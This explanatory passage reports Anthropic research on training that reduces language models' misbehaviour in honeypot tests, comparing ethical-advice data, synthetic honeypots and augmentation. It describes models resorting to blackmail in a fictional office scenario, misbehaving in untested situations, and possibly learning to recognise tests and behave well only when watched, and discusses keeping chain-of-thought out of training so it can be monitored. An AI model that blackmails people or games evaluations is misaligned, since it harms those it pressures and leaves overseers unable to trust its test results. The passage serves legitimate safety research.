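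A very different dataset generalised better. It consists of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model answers carefully, following the principles Anthropic has written for it. The model uses no tools and faces no temptation of its own. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on 3 million tokens of this advice produced the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of honeypots, and the model also did better on an older version of the separate assessment.

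The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to follow the principles more closely. When the team left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so advice on dilemmas isn't enough by itself. Kutasov and colleagues believe the dataset works because it teaches reasons as well as correct behaviour. The results fit this explanation, but the effect of teaching reasons is hard to separate from that of the general quality of the writing.

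Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. This comparison is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment because the two models differ in other ways.

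Ordinary augmentation also helped. Anthropic's safety training had consisted mostly of harmful requests in plain conversations. The team kept the requests unchanged but added varied background instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. This is similar to cropping a photograph of a cat, since it changes the surroundings without changing the correct answer. Misbehaviour on the honeypots then fell slightly but significantly faster during training, even though none of the altered conversations contained a honeypot.

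Training on a safety test is risky because a model can learn to pass the test while the underlying problem remains. Kutasov and colleagues make an exception for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak, where the test covers nearly everything that needs fixing. Blackmail in a fictional office, by contrast, is only one sign of a broader failure, so a model that has learned to avoid it may still behave badly in situations nobody tested.

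A model may also learn to recognise tests. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training on honeypots, or on examples that superficially resemble them, could teach a model to do this. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would score well, but the score would be little evidence of how it behaves in use.

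Developers also have to take care to keep a test held out, because they can train on it by accident. The "CoT" in Redwood Research's title stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers may want to keep this reasoning out of training so that they can monitor it. Published tests can also end up in later models' training text. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario.
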